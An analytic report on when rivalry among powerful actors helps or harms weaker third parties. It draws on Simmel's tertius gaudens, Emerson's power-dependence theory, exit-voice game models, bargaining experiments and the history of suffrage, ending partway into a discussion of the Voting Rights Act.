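# When rivalry among the powerful benefits weaker third parties

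## The question: when does a contest among the strong help the weak?

Rivalry between powerful actors sometimes benefits people who are far weaker than any of them. Parties competing for votes offer things to voters, and firms competing for sales offer things to customers, even though no single voter or customer could stand up to a party or a firm. Rivalry can also ruin the weak, as war often does to civilians. Two small cases illustrate most of the difference between rivalry that helps the weak and rivalry that harms them.

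Two shops that want the same customer can't take her money, so each has to persuade her to hand it over. They can cut prices, stay open later or stock what she likes. Two armies that want the same village, for its grain and its position on a road, don't need the villagers' consent. Each can take the grain without finding out which army the villagers prefer, even if they have strong views, and each has a reason to take it before the other does.

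### Competition and fighting

*Soziologie der Konkurrenz* (2008), Horst Helle's translation of a 1903 essay by the German sociologist Georg Simmel, treats competition as an indirect form of fighting. Two people fight directly when one of them already has what the other wants, such as money or a good name. The winner of a direct fight gets the prize, as when an army drives its enemy out of a village and takes it. In competition, a third person has the prize and decides who gets it, so a competitor can beat his rival and still gain nothing. In Simmel's examples, a merchant convinces the public that another merchant is unreliable, but the public then loses interest in that whole kind of goods, and a suitor drives off his rival, but the woman still does not want him.

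In a direct fight, each side spends its strength on the other, and society often keeps only what is left after the weaker power is subtracted from the stronger. In competition, each side beats its rival by winning over a third party, so a merchant studies what customers like, adapts to it, and learns to anticipate changes in taste. Competition can still ruin a rival. In one of Simmel's cases, somebody opens a magnificent store next to a small textile merchant and sells at knock-down prices until the merchant goes under. Simmel compared the two to a robber and his victim, but still called it pure competition because the newcomer won by serving the public.

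But the customer can choose which shop gets her money only because a rule outside the contest forbids the shops to rob her. Two slave raiders chasing the same captive are also rivals, and their rivalry does not help the captive. Simmel noted that the law denies competitors violence, fraud and threats, as it does everyone else, and he linked the growth of competition to the decline of slavery. People once fought over a human being in order to own him. As slavery ceases, he wrote, "the necessity arises to win him over via his soul", so rivals compete to persuade him instead.

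Simmel's list of ways to win people over includes persuading and offering more, but also threatening, which leaves the third party in a very different position. This report therefore distinguishes courting from coercion. Courting means competing by offering the weak party something so that it chooses you. Coercion means getting its cooperation by making refusal worse. An army that needs trenches can get villagers to dig them by paying them or by threatening to burn their houses if they refuse.

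### The third who gains

In *The Number of Members as Determining the Sociological Form of the Group*, Simmel called the person who profits from other people's rivalry the *tertius gaudens*, Latin for "the third who rejoices". His fullest example was the buying public under free competition. Buyers depend completely on sellers as a group but hardly at all on any one seller, so they can make each purchase conditional on price and quality. If the sellers formed a coalition, the advantage would immediately pass to them.

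The third party needs only enough weight to tip the balance between the other two, so a tiny party in an evenly split parliament can set hard terms. It must also be able to name those terms. Simmel thought that a woman with two admirers could not exploit her position as a buyer would, because her feelings decide the matter and she cannot offer them to the higher bidder. *The Austrian Tertius Gaudens* (Liljenberg, 2005) brought the idea back into economics and added that buyers gain less from disunity among sellers the more they rely on one supplier. For example, a factory built around one maker's parts may gain very little when that maker's rivals cut their prices.

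The result is much worse for a third party that has no freedom to give or refuse. Simmel, in *Superiority and Subordination as Subject-matter of Sociology II*, described a small state that depends equally on two powerful neighbours. Each neighbour demands the state's whole strength and blames it for whatever the other forced it to do. Children of quarrelling parents are in a similar position. Such a subordinate will often be "crushed between the colliding interests of his superiors". The same happens to the village on the road when one army takes its grain at gunpoint and the other arrives and punishes it for feeding the enemy.

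Simmel expected the reverse as soon as the subordinate had any power of its own and some freedom to use it. His evidence came from feudal law, under which an unfree man could have only one master, while a vassal could accept land from several lords and swear fealty to each. Vassals gained a good deal of security and independence this way. Rival lords existed in both cases, but only the vassal could deal with more than one. The comparison is only suggestive, since vassals also had land and arms, which could explain some of their security.

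The third party that gains from a contest may also be the strongest of the three, so the mechanism does not inherently favour the weak. Simmel's examples include English employers who could hold down the wages of one trade by threatening to give its work to another, and the Norman kings of England, whose Saxon and Norman subjects had no common body of law to invoke against them.

### Terms

Rivals are powerful actors that compete with one another. A weak party, or third party, is an actor that the contest may affect and that is much weaker than any rival.

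A rival depends on a weak party when it would lose more without that party's cooperation than it gains by mistreating that party. This is narrower than the everyday meaning of "depends". A shop that could cheat a tourist out of a large sum and never see her again does not depend on her, even if it wants her business. It may well depend on her if it has no chance to cheat her, or if she can warn the next hundred tourists.

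Withholding means refusing to cooperate, or cooperating with another rival instead, when the weak party can bear the consequences. A village cannot withhold cooperation from an army in this sense if soldiers will burn it down for refusing. A party's exit option is what it gets if it leaves or refuses. Coercion makes the exit option worse, while courting leaves it unchanged and improves the offer.

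Rivals may also stop competing. Simmel's booksellers agree to cap their discounts at 5 or 10 percent because each knows that the others would match any deeper cut and they would all lose money. Their customers miss out on the deeper discounts. In tacit collusion, rivals hold back without an agreement because each expects the others to retaliate if it doesn't.

The last term is "bystander", which means a weak party that no rival needs and that cannot harm any of them. Factory-farmed animals nearly fit this definition. Dickens (2026) argues in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties* that liberal societies protect people by spreading power and rights among them, and that this has failed to help animals, which cannot assert rights.

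### Better off than what?

The claim that rivalry helps the weak can mean that a weak party does better during a contest than it would under one unopposed power, or that it does well in absolute terms. Either can be true without the other. A weak party may do badly during a contest but still better than it would under a single power, or do well but not as well as it would under a single power.

Suppose a village harvests 100 sacks of grain and needs 60 to get through the winter. Under a single lord it keeps 40. With two lords competing for tenants it keeps 50, so the rivalry helps the villagers, but they still starve. Now suppose the village has a milder lord who leaves it 80 sacks. A second lord arrives and starts a war, and the soldiers eat and trample grain until only 65 sacks remain. Everyone survives the winter, but the rivalry has left the villagers with 15 fewer sacks. An observer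 who sees two lords and well-fed villagers could easily credit the rivalry by mistake. In the first case, someone could correctly show that two lords are better than one, but mistake this for evidence that the villagers live well.

The economist Mancur Olson gave the best-known argument that rivalry can fail even the comparative test. In Olson (1993), *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, the rivals are "roving bandits" who compete to steal from the same population. Their uncoordinated theft destroys any reason to invest or produce, since a farmer who plants more only has more to lose. Little is then left for the people or the bandits. Both can do better if one bandit settles down, monopolises the theft and takes it as taxes. Because this "stationary bandit" will also tax what his subjects produce next year, he has a reason to keep the peace and supply other public goods.

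In *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006), the economist Tyler Cowen is not fully convinced by Olson's argument, much of which assumes a ruler who behaves roughly like a profit-maximising firm. He offers Stalin and Mao as stationary bandits of another kind. His objection shows that "one unopposed power" is a vague baseline, because outcomes depend heavily on who holds the power, though it doesn't show that roving bandits are better. A fair comparison keeps the powers' aims fixed and changes only their number, since comparing two greedy lords with one saint, or with one Stalin, mostly measures the difference in character.

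People often make another comparison without saying so, with what the weak party had before the powerful arrived. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, separates this from what bargaining guarantees. In bargaining theory each side can count only on its disagreement point, which is what it would get without an agreement, and a strong party may be able to lower the weak party's. Suppose the village again has 100 sacks and no lord. A lord arrives who can burn the fields and leave it 20. He offers to let it keep 40, and the villagers sensibly accept, since 40 is twice what they would get by refusing. They are still 60 sacks worse off than if he had never come. Mohseni points out that a deal can be peaceful, efficient and acceptable to both sides and still leave the weaker side worse off than if the two had never met. So a weak party's willingness to cooperate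 with one of the rivals, or even its preference for that rival over the others, is poor evidence that it is doing well.

### The claim and its competitors

The examples of the shops and the village suggest that rivalry protects the weak only where the strong depend on them. The shops need the customer to agree to buy, while the armies can take whatever they need from the villagers. But dependence may not be enough. Lords depended on their serfs' labour, yet serfs fared worse than customers. Simmel's contrast between the unfree man and the vassal suggests a second condition, that the weak party can withhold what the rivals need.

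The word "only" makes this a strong claim, and Simmel's essay on the third who gains describes two kinds of case that challenge it, because the third party benefits without anyone needing its cooperation. In the first, two powers keep each other occupied, and a third keeps something that one of them would otherwise have contested. In the second, a power helps a third party in order to annoy its opponent. Simmel held, for example, that the English laws protecting labour came at first partly from the Tories' spite against Liberal manufacturers.

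A defender of the claim can answer that these benefits are windfalls, which the third party did nothing to bring about and can do nothing to keep if the quarrel moves elsewhere. This answer has some merit, but it can explain away any counterexample unless protection has a fixed meaning. Protection should mean that a rival that would otherwise gain by mistreating a weak party has a lasting reason not to. Spite can do a weak party a lot of good for a while without supplying such a reason. If rivals with no need of a weak party treated it well for a long time, against their immediate interest, the claim would be in doubt, or at least something other than need would be protecting it.

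Three other accounts of what that something is compete with the claim:

- Rivalry protects by itself, because powers that check one another leave none of them free to tyrannise; Naam (2026), in *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, appeals in this spirit to the record of plural societies, which he credits with doing the most for people's freedom and well-being.
- Shared rules protect, a view that Mohseni traces to the economist Robin Hanson, for whom a law that all parties accept matters more than whether they share values.
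- Moral concern protects, as when people pass laws against cruelty to animals that have no votes and no way to bargain.

People now ask this question about AI because some expect humans to become the weak third party in a contest among AI systems, each far more capable than any human. Mohseni argues that these systems would compete for human cooperation only while they needed it. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) likewise treats AI's dependence on humans as a partial protection that may weaken.

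## How need and choice give a weak party leverage

In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), the sociologist Richard Emerson proposed that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. B's dependence rises with how much B wants something A controls and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere. A builder who badly wants a loan depends heavily on the only lender in town. If a second lender opens, the first loses power over her, even though she wants the loan as much as before.

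The rule is a premise of Emerson's theory, not an empirical finding, and he left open exactly how need and alternatives combine. It is mainly useful because it makes people consider how much each side depends on the other. The army that wants trenches dug depends on the villagers, but the villagers also depend on the army not to burn their houses. Knowing only that the army needs diggers is therefore not enough to predict who will get their way. Emerson subtracted one side's power from the other's and called the difference a power advantage.

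Emerson illustrated the effect of alternatives with a boy and a girl who have only each other to play with and take turns choosing the game. When a third child moves in nearby and befriends the girl, she depends less on the boy, and Emerson expected her to start getting her way more often. The boy could respond by caring less about playing, finding other friends, making her want his company more, or joining forces with the newcomer so that she has to deal with them as a pair. Emerson saw trade unions as an example of this last response.

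The rule sets no threshold for how much the strong must need the weak before treating them better, and it leaves out what the strong gain by treating them badly. A small game supplies both.

### A citizen and a government

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people who are unhappy with a firm, an organisation or a state can leave or complain. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) models this choice as a game between one citizen and one government.

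Before the game starts, the government has taken something from the citizen, perhaps money or a civil right, that is worth 1 to either of them. The citizen can leave, put up with the loss, or protest. If she protests, the government either gives the benefit back or ignores her, and if it ignores her, she either leaves or stays. Clark and colleagues count any withdrawal of support as leaving, not only emigration, so a citizen can also leave by voting for another party, moving savings abroad or working less.

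Three other numbers matter. L is what the government gains from keeping the citizen's support. E is what the citizen gets by leaving, where staying and accepting the loss counts as 0. The burden of protesting is c, which could be a lost afternoon or the risk of prison.

| What happens | Citizen gets | Government gets |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves at once | E | 1 |
| She stays and keeps quiet | 0 | 1 + L |
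| She protests and gets the benefit back | 1 − c | L |
| She protests, fails and leaves | E − c | 1 |
| She protests, fails and stays | −c | 1 + L |

We can solve the game by working backward from the last move. A citizen whose protest has failed leaves if E is above 0, and otherwise stays. The government can predict this. If she would leave, it gets 1 by ignoring her and L by giving in, so it gives in when L is above 1. If she would stay, it gets 1 + L by ignoring her, which is always more than L. So the government gives in only if it depends on her (L > 1) and she is able to withhold support (E > 0).

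Suppose L = 1.5, E = 0.3 and c = 0.2. If the government ignores a protest, the citizen leaves and the government gets 1. It gets 1.5 by giving in, so it gives in. The citizen therefore gets 0.8 by protesting, compared with 0.3 by leaving and 0 by keeping quiet.

If L falls to 0.8, the government would rather have the benefit than keep the citizen. She can see that a protest would fail and reduce her payoff by 0.2, so she leaves at once and gets 0.3. Her exit option still limits her loss, but it gives her no influence.

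If L goes back to 1.5 and E falls to −0.1, leaving is worse for the citizen than staying. She keeps quiet and gets 0, while the government gets 2.5, its best result in any of these cases. She would gain nothing if the government needed her more. Even at L = 10, it would keep both the benefit and the citizen, because it knows she won't leave.

Suppose repression raises the cost of protest, c, to 0.8, with L = 1.5 and E = 0.3 again. The government would still give in to a protest, but the citizen would net only 0.2, so she leaves. Clark and colleagues use this case to explain why wealthy people under repressive regimes often leave when they could have made the government back down.

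A government that can foresee a successful protest has little reason to provoke one. In an extended version of the game, the government first decides whether to take the benefit, and a protest lowers the government's payoff too. If the government depends on a citizen who can leave, it never takes the benefit. With L = 1.5, it gets 1.5 by leaving her alone and less if it takes the benefit and she then protests or leaves. She is protected without having to act, so she stays quiet. A citizen who can't leave also stays quiet, so silence is poor evidence of who has power.

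The game overstates the citizen's leverage in one respect, because the government has to take the whole benefit or none of it. If it could take any part, then with E = 0.3 it could take 0.7 and let her keep 0.3, and she would have no reason to leave. The government would then have to give her only as much as she could get by leaving, which might be little. *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* (Gehlbach 2006), another formal version of Hirschman's argument, allows this kind of division. In that model, members who have a say in policy get a share of what everyone saves when nobody leaves.

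Governments may also be unsure who can leave. Clark and colleagues show that this uncertainty can help a citizen who can't leave, because she can protest as if she could. Suppose that both kinds of citizen protest, and that the government believes there is a probability p that this one would leave if ignored. Its expected payoff is 1 + L(1 − p) if it ignores her and L if it gives in, so it gives in once p reaches 1/L. At L = 1.5 that requires a two-thirds chance that she would leave, while at L = 10 a one-in-ten chance is enough. A government that needs her enough can therefore give in to a doubtful threat, but it won't give in to one that everyone knows is empty.

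### A second buyer

E is given in the citizen's game. One possible source of it is a rival who wants her support. A bargaining game shows how much having such a rival is worth to her.

A weak party W could have a skill that is worth 10 to a buyer A and nothing to W alone. A second buyer B later arrives and also values the skill at 10, but one buyer is enough to realise the full 10. The lecture notes *Coalitional games* and Modica, in *Class notes on Cooperative Games*, analyse games of this type with two standard tools. The Shapley value gives each player the average amount they add when the players join one at a time, taken over every possible order. The core is the set of divisions that no group of players could improve on by dealing only among themselves.

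With one buyer, the two players can join in either order. If W joins first, W adds nothing, because a skill without a buyer earns nothing. If A joins first, W adds 10. W adds 5 on average, so the Shapley value splits the money evenly. Neither player can earn anything alone, so the core includes every split of the 10, from W getting nothing to W getting it all.

With two buyers there are six orders. The table also includes a case in which B values the skill at only 6.

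| Order of joining | W adds, if B values the skill at 10 | W adds, if B values it at 6 |
|---|---|---|
| W, A, B | 0 | 0 |
| W, B, A | 0 | 0 |
| A, W, B | 10 | 10 |
| B, W, A | 10 | 6 |
| A, B, W | 10 | 10 |
| B, A, W | 10 | 10 |
| **Average** | **40/6 = 6.67** | **36/6 = 6** |

An equally keen rival raises W's Shapley value from 5 to 6.67. In the core, W gets all 10. If W and A agree that W gets 8 and A keeps 2, B is left with nothing and would rather offer W 9. A can answer with 9.5, and the bidding continues until W gets everything. Formally, W and A can make 10 by themselves, so together they must get at least 10, which leaves B with 0. The same argument applied to W and B leaves A with 0.

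When B values the skill at only 6, W should sell to A, but A must pay at least 6 because B would pay up to that amount. The core contains every price from 6 to 10, and the price within that range depends on how well W and A bargain. In general, if B values the skill at some amount b no greater than 10, W gets at least b in the core, and W's Shapley value is 5 + b/6, so a rival who places a low value on the skill helps W only a little.

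Now suppose A and B can make the 10 together and W adds nothing to any group. Every entry in W's column is 0, so the average is also 0. Adding more rivals adds more zeros to the column, which leaves the average unchanged. W also gets nothing in the core, since the others can share the whole 10 without W.

Even a useful W can do badly if many others are just as useful. Suppose two buyers each need one worker, each pairing makes 10, and three identical workers want the jobs. The core gives every worker 0, despite the two rival buyers, because whoever is left without a job would undercut the other two. The Shapley value gives each worker 2.33. Modica treats the core's result as unreasonable in games like this because a small change in numbers reverses it. With two more buyers, workers would be the scarce side, and the core would give them the full 10 from each pairing. Still, under both measures,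 competition among the weak can undo much of what they gain from competition among the strong.

People who play W's part in experiments do gain from having more possible partners. Murnighan and Roth (1980), in *Effects of Group Size and Communication Availability on Coalition Bargaining*, gave one student in each group a right shoe and each of the others a left shoe. A pair sold for 100 points, so the owner of the right shoe needed one partner and could choose among several. The owner averaged 62.8 points with two possible partners and 87.1 with six, close to the Shapley values of 66.7 and 85.7. Only 60 of the 500 deals gave the owner 99 points or more, which is near the core. Their earlier three-player experiment, *The Effects of Communication and Information Availability in an Experimental Study* (1977), also produced results near the Shapley value and well short of the core.

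Half of the groups in the 1980 experiment could exchange written messages. More than half of the 1,845 messages were appeals among the left-shoe owners to stick together and stop giving so much away. The appeals partly worked. With six possible partners, the right-shoe owner averaged 95.4 points in groups without messages and 78.8 in groups with them. Rivals who collude completely act as a single buyer, and W is back to bargaining over an even split.

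The experiments are good evidence that a person gets better terms when more rivals need them, but weaker evidence about anyone who is weak in other ways. The rules stopped the other students from taking the right shoe, and a student who refused an offer lost only the points.

### Putting need and choice together

The citizen's game includes need and an exit option but no rival, while the bargaining game includes rivals but assumes that W can refuse them. None of these authors combines the two games, so the combination is this report's own.

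Rivalry affects W's leverage through the exit option, E. If W leaves A, it can deal with B, so B's bid sets the value of E. A rival that values W at 6 can raise E to as much as 6, while one that has no use for W leaves E unchanged. L comes from A's own need for W and is the reason A would mind losing it. In these models, neither rivalry nor need protects W on its own. The rivals have no reason to bid if nobody needs W, and even if A needs W badly, A can ignore whatever B would have offered if W can't get to B.

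West Germany was next door to East Germany and willing to take in its citizens. According to Clark and colleagues, the East German communist regime had understood by 1961 that it relied on its citizens to keep the economy going, and it built the Berlin Wall to stop them leaving. For decades afterwards, East Germans stayed mostly quiet, and many observers concluded that the regime could manage without their support. In May 1989 the border between Hungary and Austria opened, giving East Germans a way out. Protests followed in Leipzig and East Berlin, and the regime eventually opened the Wall. The order of events fits the model well, but other things, including Soviet policy, also changed in those months, so the new exit route can't fully explain the outcome.

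A weak party's alternatives can come from sources other than rivalry among the powerful. A villager who owns a field can turn down a lord even if there is no other lord to work for. Clark and colleagues make a similar point about investors and workers. A government may depend on both equally and still treat investors better, because investors can usually move their money more easily than workers can move themselves.

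Rivalry can also raise L, because a ruler who loses an engineer to an enemy loses her work and must also face an enemy who has it. This makes her more valuable to keep, but it could also make the ruler more willing to lock her up. So the division between what rivalry contributes and what need contributes is only approximate.

### Can having no way out help?

Schoppa, in *Taking Voice Seriously*, disputes the idea that power comes only from being able to leave. People may organise because they can't leave. If a dictator raises the price of water fivefold, nobody can do without it, so people who would otherwise have looked after themselves have a reason to act together. People who stay for years in the same neighbourhood or workplace also get to know one another, which makes it easier to organise. When leaving is possible but moderately hard, this pressure can weaken. If the parents who complain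 most move their children to private schools, the public school loses its critics, and the people running it may be glad to see them go. Schoppa therefore expects governments to respond best when leaving is either very easy or impossible, and worst in between.

Part of this disagreement is about what "exit" means. Clark and colleagues count any withdrawal of support as exit, so a rebellion or a strike is an exit even if everyone stays where they are. Schoppa accepts that, under their assumptions, an organised group must still be able to threaten to withhold its loyalty. He adds an account of how people get that ability. Suppose a villager who stops work alone goes hungry and gets −0.1. If the whole village stops together and shares its stores, each villager might get 0.3. No villager had a usable exit option alone, but the group has one, and being stuck in the same place helped to create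 it. This is a gap in the citizen's game, which treats E as fixed.

Schoppa also argues that protest can work by giving rulers information. An unsure ruler might raise water prices in steps and stop at the first sign that people are organising. That ruler is still responding to a possible threat, much like the government that gives in when it sees a one-in-ten chance of losing someone it badly needs.

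His other example fits the model less easily. A ruler who wants to tax next year's harvest doesn't want peasants to eat their seed corn, so he has a reason to set up councils that tell him when taxes are too high. He gains by listening even if the peasants could never refuse to pay. Here the ruler's need alone protects the peasants, but only as far as his revenue requires. They keep their seed corn and perhaps enough food to work, as they would under Olson's stationary bandit, while anything more still depends on what they can withhold.

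Schoppa derives his curves of responsiveness from theory and ends by calling for experiments and observational studies to test them. East Germany is a difficult case for his argument. Its citizens had almost no exit for 28 years and were mostly quiet, then protested in large numbers after one opened. Being trapped may help people to organise under some conditions, but it clearly isn't enough by itself.

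### What the models leave out

Clark and colleagues deliberately set aside the difficulty of organising and consider groups that have overcome it or never faced it. This leaves out most of the problem in a large population. A government would collapse if a million taxpayers left together, but it may hardly notice if one leaves, so L for her alone is close to 0. Each of the million might also prefer to let the others take the risk. Organising can still help: if the three workers facing two buyers bargain as one, their joint Shapley value rises from 7 to 10, or from 2.33 to 3.33 each. The calculation doesn't include the cost of meetings, the risk of being sacked, or the temptation for one worker to make a private deal.

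The models also leave little room for force. The bargaining game assumes that A can't use W's skill unless W agrees. If A could force W to work at no cost, A could make the 10 without W's agreement. That agreement would then add nothing, so W's Shapley value would be 0 even though W did all the work. In the citizen's game, force would lower E, but the government can't choose E. Real governments can lower it, for instance by building a wall to keep citizens in, and a government that depends heavily on its citizens has a strong motive to do so. L can also change, for instance when a government finds oil and no longer relies on taxpayers.

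Finally, the players in these games don't care what happens to each other, though real people often do. Lu and Stancsics (2024), in *Characterizing Multiplayer Free-Form Bargaining*, had students in Zurich divide 100 points in groups of three, with five minutes to chat. In one version, two players could make the whole 100 and the third added nothing. The Shapley value gives the third player 0, but the students gave that player about 20 on average, and an equal three-way split was the most common result.

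In another version of the experiment, the group could make nothing without one particular player, who could make 90 with either of the others or 100 with both. That player's Shapley value is 63, but the player received only about 41 on average. So a sense of fairness helped the players with little or no bargaining power at the needed player's expense. It is unclear how far this applies outside the laboratory. The students were bargaining over small sums with people much like themselves. Their roles also changed between rounds, so anyone could be the useless player next time, whereas a lord doesn't expect to become a peasant.

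## Elections and checks and balances: protection for those who can vote

Elections make powerful rivals depend on much weaker people, because a party can't win office without votes. With a secret ballot, a voter can withhold her vote or give it to another party with almost no risk. Many constitutions also set powerful officials against one another, and people often credit this arrangement with protecting everyone, including those who have no vote. Most countries with one of these mechanisms also have the other, so it is easy to credit the wrong one for protecting people.

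### Madison's two controls

James Madison distinguished elections from checks and balances in *Federalist 51*, an essay he published in February 1788 to win support for the proposed US Constitution. He called "a dependence on the people" the "primary control on the government", but thought experience had shown that "auxiliary precautions" were also necessary.

The primary control works through elections, since officials who want to stay in office have to keep enough voters on their side. The auxiliary precautions work through rivalry between officials. Each branch has the power to resist the others, and its members have a personal motive to use it, because their own standing depends on that of their office. As Madison put it, "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." He wanted the members of each branch to have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others, and not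 to depend on the other branches for their pay, since a judge whose salary the legislature can cut is not truly independent. He expected the legislature to be the strongest branch in a republic, so he divided it into two houses with different methods of election. The split between state and federal governments added another check.

This system doesn't require officials to care about the public, but it protects the public only where some official's interests are at stake. A president who vetoes bills because they weaken the presidency has no similar reason to veto a bill that doesn't affect the presidency but ruins people who can't vote.

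Madison also worried that a majority of voters would mistreat everyone else. Elections don't prevent this, because they make the government depend on the majority. *Federalist No. 10* (1787) defined a faction as a group of citizens, large or small, who share a passion or interest that conflicts with other people's rights or with the lasting interests of the community. Voters can defeat a minority faction at the polls, but a majority faction can vote itself what it wants, as when debtors outnumber creditors and vote to cancel debts. Madison did not expect morality or religion to restrain such a majority, because he thought both became less effective as more people acted together.

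Madison's remedy was a large republic. Suppose a small one has 60 farmers and 40 merchants, so the farmers can put all the taxes on the merchants. If it joins a larger union in which no trade makes up more than 20 percent of voters, any majority needs at least three trades. Their members will agree on fewer ways to exploit others, and they will find it harder to discover that they agree and to act together. Madison made the same argument about religion, where he expected a large number of sects to keep any one from oppressing the rest.

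This part of his argument does involve need, since each trade is a possible partner in a future majority. A group without votes cannot help form one. The size of the union may even hurt such a group, because it also makes it harder to assemble a majority that wants to help it.

### Dahl's objection

The political scientist Robert Dahl argued in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956) that constitutional checks are neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent tyranny. Britain may not have needed them. Its cabinet normally controls the House of Commons, and when Dahl wrote no court could strike down an Act of Parliament, yet Britain had not become a tyranny. Several Latin American republics adopted a separation of powers much like the American one and still fell under dictators. Dahl concluded that social conditions are what prevent tyranny. According to Wikisum's *Preface to democratic theory*,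 a set of student notes on the book, the reason is that democratic institutions do not enforce themselves.

A defender of Madison can reply that checks may make tyranny less likely even if they are neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent it, just as seat belts make surviving a crash more likely. Testing this requires comparing similar societies with and without checks, and a few contrasting countries don't provide that comparison. Madison also relies on a social condition, the variety of interests in a large republic, so his view is closer to Dahl's than it first appears. *Robert Dahl, A Preface to Democratic Theory*, a handbook chapter on the book, finds that Dahl's theory shares Madison's aim, since it tries to ensure that nobody can impose their will on everyone else.

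Neither elections nor checks and balances offer much to people outside the political system. Dahl thought American politics gave a hearing to active groups that others accepted as legitimate. He observed that Black southerners had not been an active group until shortly before he wrote, and he counted people as inactive even when law or violence kept them out of politics.

### People whose votes nobody needed

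From 1789 to 1865, Congress, presidents and courts checked one another while slavery continued, and by 1860 nearly four million people were enslaved. Party competition didn't help them either. In the 1840s, Whigs and Democrats fought close elections across much of the South, and each party told white voters that the other couldn't be trusted to protect slavery. Under the Constitution, three-fifths of the enslaved population also counted toward a state's seats in the House of Representatives. Slave states gained seats from people who could not vote, which strengthened the politicians who kept them enslaved.

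What happened next comes closer to an experiment, because Black men gained the vote and then lost it while the separation of powers stayed in place. Cascio and Washington (2012) review this history in *Valuing the Vote*. After the Civil War, when Black men could vote, Black southerners gained school funding, civil rights and labour laws. From 1890 onwards, southern states kept them from voting with poll taxes, literacy tests, all-white primaries and other devices. For about fifty years, fewer than 10% of Black southerners were on the electoral rolls, and resources for Black schools fell sharply. Federal troops had also left and white violence had grown, so losing the vote can't account for everything. But the checks between branches clearly didn't make up for the loss of the vote.

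In 1943, a famine in Bengal, then part of British India, killed between two and three million people by most estimates. A minority of adults in Bengal elected a provincial assembly, but the War Cabinet in London controlled the shipping and repeatedly approved less grain than officials in India asked for. Bengalis could not vote for the parliament that the cabinet answered to. The economist Amartya Sen, who saw the famine as a child, later argued that no substantial famine had ever occurred in an independent democracy with a fairly free press. A government that has to face voters and newspapers has a strong reason to prevent famine. India remained very poor after independence in 1947 but had no famine on that scale again.

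Bengal is a weaker test than it first seems. The main British parties were governing in coalition, and Britain held no general election between 1935 and 1945, so the parties were hardly competing for anyone's vote. Japan had also cut off rice from Burma, and ships were scarce. If Bengalis had been able to vote in British elections, they might have got more grain from London, but it is hard to say how much.

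### Does party competition help the have-nots?

In *Southern Politics in State and Nation* (1949), the political scientist V. O. Key argued that poor people lose when one party rules without serious opposition, as Democrats then did in most of the South. Politicians in a one-party state form loose factions around personalities and local loyalties. These factions keep changing, so voters can't easily tell whom to reward or blame, and no faction lasts long enough to carry out a large programme. Two parties in a close race have a reason to look for new supporters, and many of the people who vote only in close elections are poor.

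*Party Competition and Policy Liberalism* (Baumann, Nelson and Neumann, 2021) quotes Key's remark that many of the have-nots "never get into the ring", which leaves professional politicians with little incentive to appeal to them. His hypothesis therefore requires both competition and poor people who might vote.

Later research supports the first half fairly well. Gamm and Kousser (2021), in *Life, Literacy, and the Pursuit of Prosperity*, scored how evenly two parties divided each state's legislature. Alabama scored 0.9 percent in 1940, when Democrats held all but one legislative seat. Illinois scored 99.2 percent in 1970. The two states differ in too many ways for a direct comparison to be very informative, so Gamm and Kousser compared each state with itself over time, while accounting for changes that affected all states. Michigan's score, for example, rose from 0 percent in 1920 to 97.3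 percent in 1970.

Gamm and Kousser found that states spent more on services for the general public, such as education, health and transport, when party competition was stronger, and that this spending led to longer lives and fewer infant deaths. They did not expect competition to raise spending on "human services", which they grouped with prisons. Their results are good evidence that rivalry helps a state's residents in general, but don't show that parties were bidding for the poor in particular. Besley, Persson and Sturm (2010), in *Political Competition, Policy and Growth*, found that competition affected state policy both inside and outside the South.

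Using measures built from nearly 150 state policies between 1936 and 2014, Baumann and colleagues found that competition was associated with more liberal economic policy, as Key expected. They also found weaker evidence that it was associated with less liberal social policy, which they had predicted because poorer Americans tend to be more conservative than richer ones on issues such as abortion and gay rights. If they are right, parties that court poor voters may do so partly at the expense of a smaller and less popular group.

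Evidence on the second half of Key's hypothesis comes mostly from studies of who votes. Baumann and colleagues cite work from the 1990s by Kim Hill, Jan Leighley and a co-author, who found more generous welfare policies in states where poor people made up a larger share of the electorate. Avery and Peffley (2003) found that states with larger lower-class populations tended to adopt stricter welfare rules. So larger numbers alone didn't help poor people, and may have made other voters more hostile to them. These findings are correlations, and generous policies could also encourage poor people to vote.

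The effects of voting and competition are especially hard to separate in the South, because each helped to produce the other. Wright, an economic historian, argues that the Voting Rights Act of 1965 brought the region more than 25 years of vigorous two-party competition. In 1970, new Black voters helped moderate Democrats defeat segregationists in several states.

### What changes when more people can vote

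Studies of sudden changes in the electorate give stronger evidence of cause and effect. American women gained the vote at different times in different states, mostly between 1869 and 1920, and 29 of the 48 states had given them at least a partial vote before the Nineteenth Amendment extended it nationwide. In *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History*, Grant Miller (2008) checked whether each state's trends changed abruptly around the date of its suffrage law. Local spending on public health rose quickly after women gained the vote, and it paid for door-to-door hygiene campaigns. Child mortality fell by 8 to 15 percent, or about 20,000 fewer deaths a year nationwide. Only deaths from infectious diseases that better hygiene could prevent declined, which makes a general rise in living standards a less likely explanation.

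States that were already becoming healthier might also have been quicker to let women vote. *Women's Preferences and Child Survival in American History* (Miller, 2006), an earlier draft of the study, tests for this. Child mortality did not change unusually just before the laws passed, and the effects were similar in states that chose women's suffrage and states that had to accept it under the amendment.

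Politicians began to respond before they knew how women would vote. In 1921 Congress passed the Sheppard-Towner Act, which funded health care and advice for mothers and young children. The draft quotes a historian who thought Congress acted mainly out of fear of punishment at the polls. This resembles the citizen's game, in which a government that badly needs support gives in to a threat that may not be real. Women did not vote as a bloc, and Congress let the programme lapse in 1929. Morgan-Collins (2018) notes that some of the early gains from women's suffrage were later reversed. The timing suggests that politicians stopped courting women once the threat looked weaker, though doctors' organisations also opposed the Act.

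The Voting Rights Act allowed a sharper comparison because it removed literacy tests in the seven southern states that still used them, while the other four had none. Cascio and Washington report that average Black registration rose from 33.8 to 56.5 percent between 1964 and 1968 in the states with tests, and from 60 to 71.4 percent in the others. They then looked at whether state money moved towards counties with larger Black populations, and whether it moved more in the states that had lost their tests. Comparing these states with the other four helps to rule out changes across the South as an explanation.

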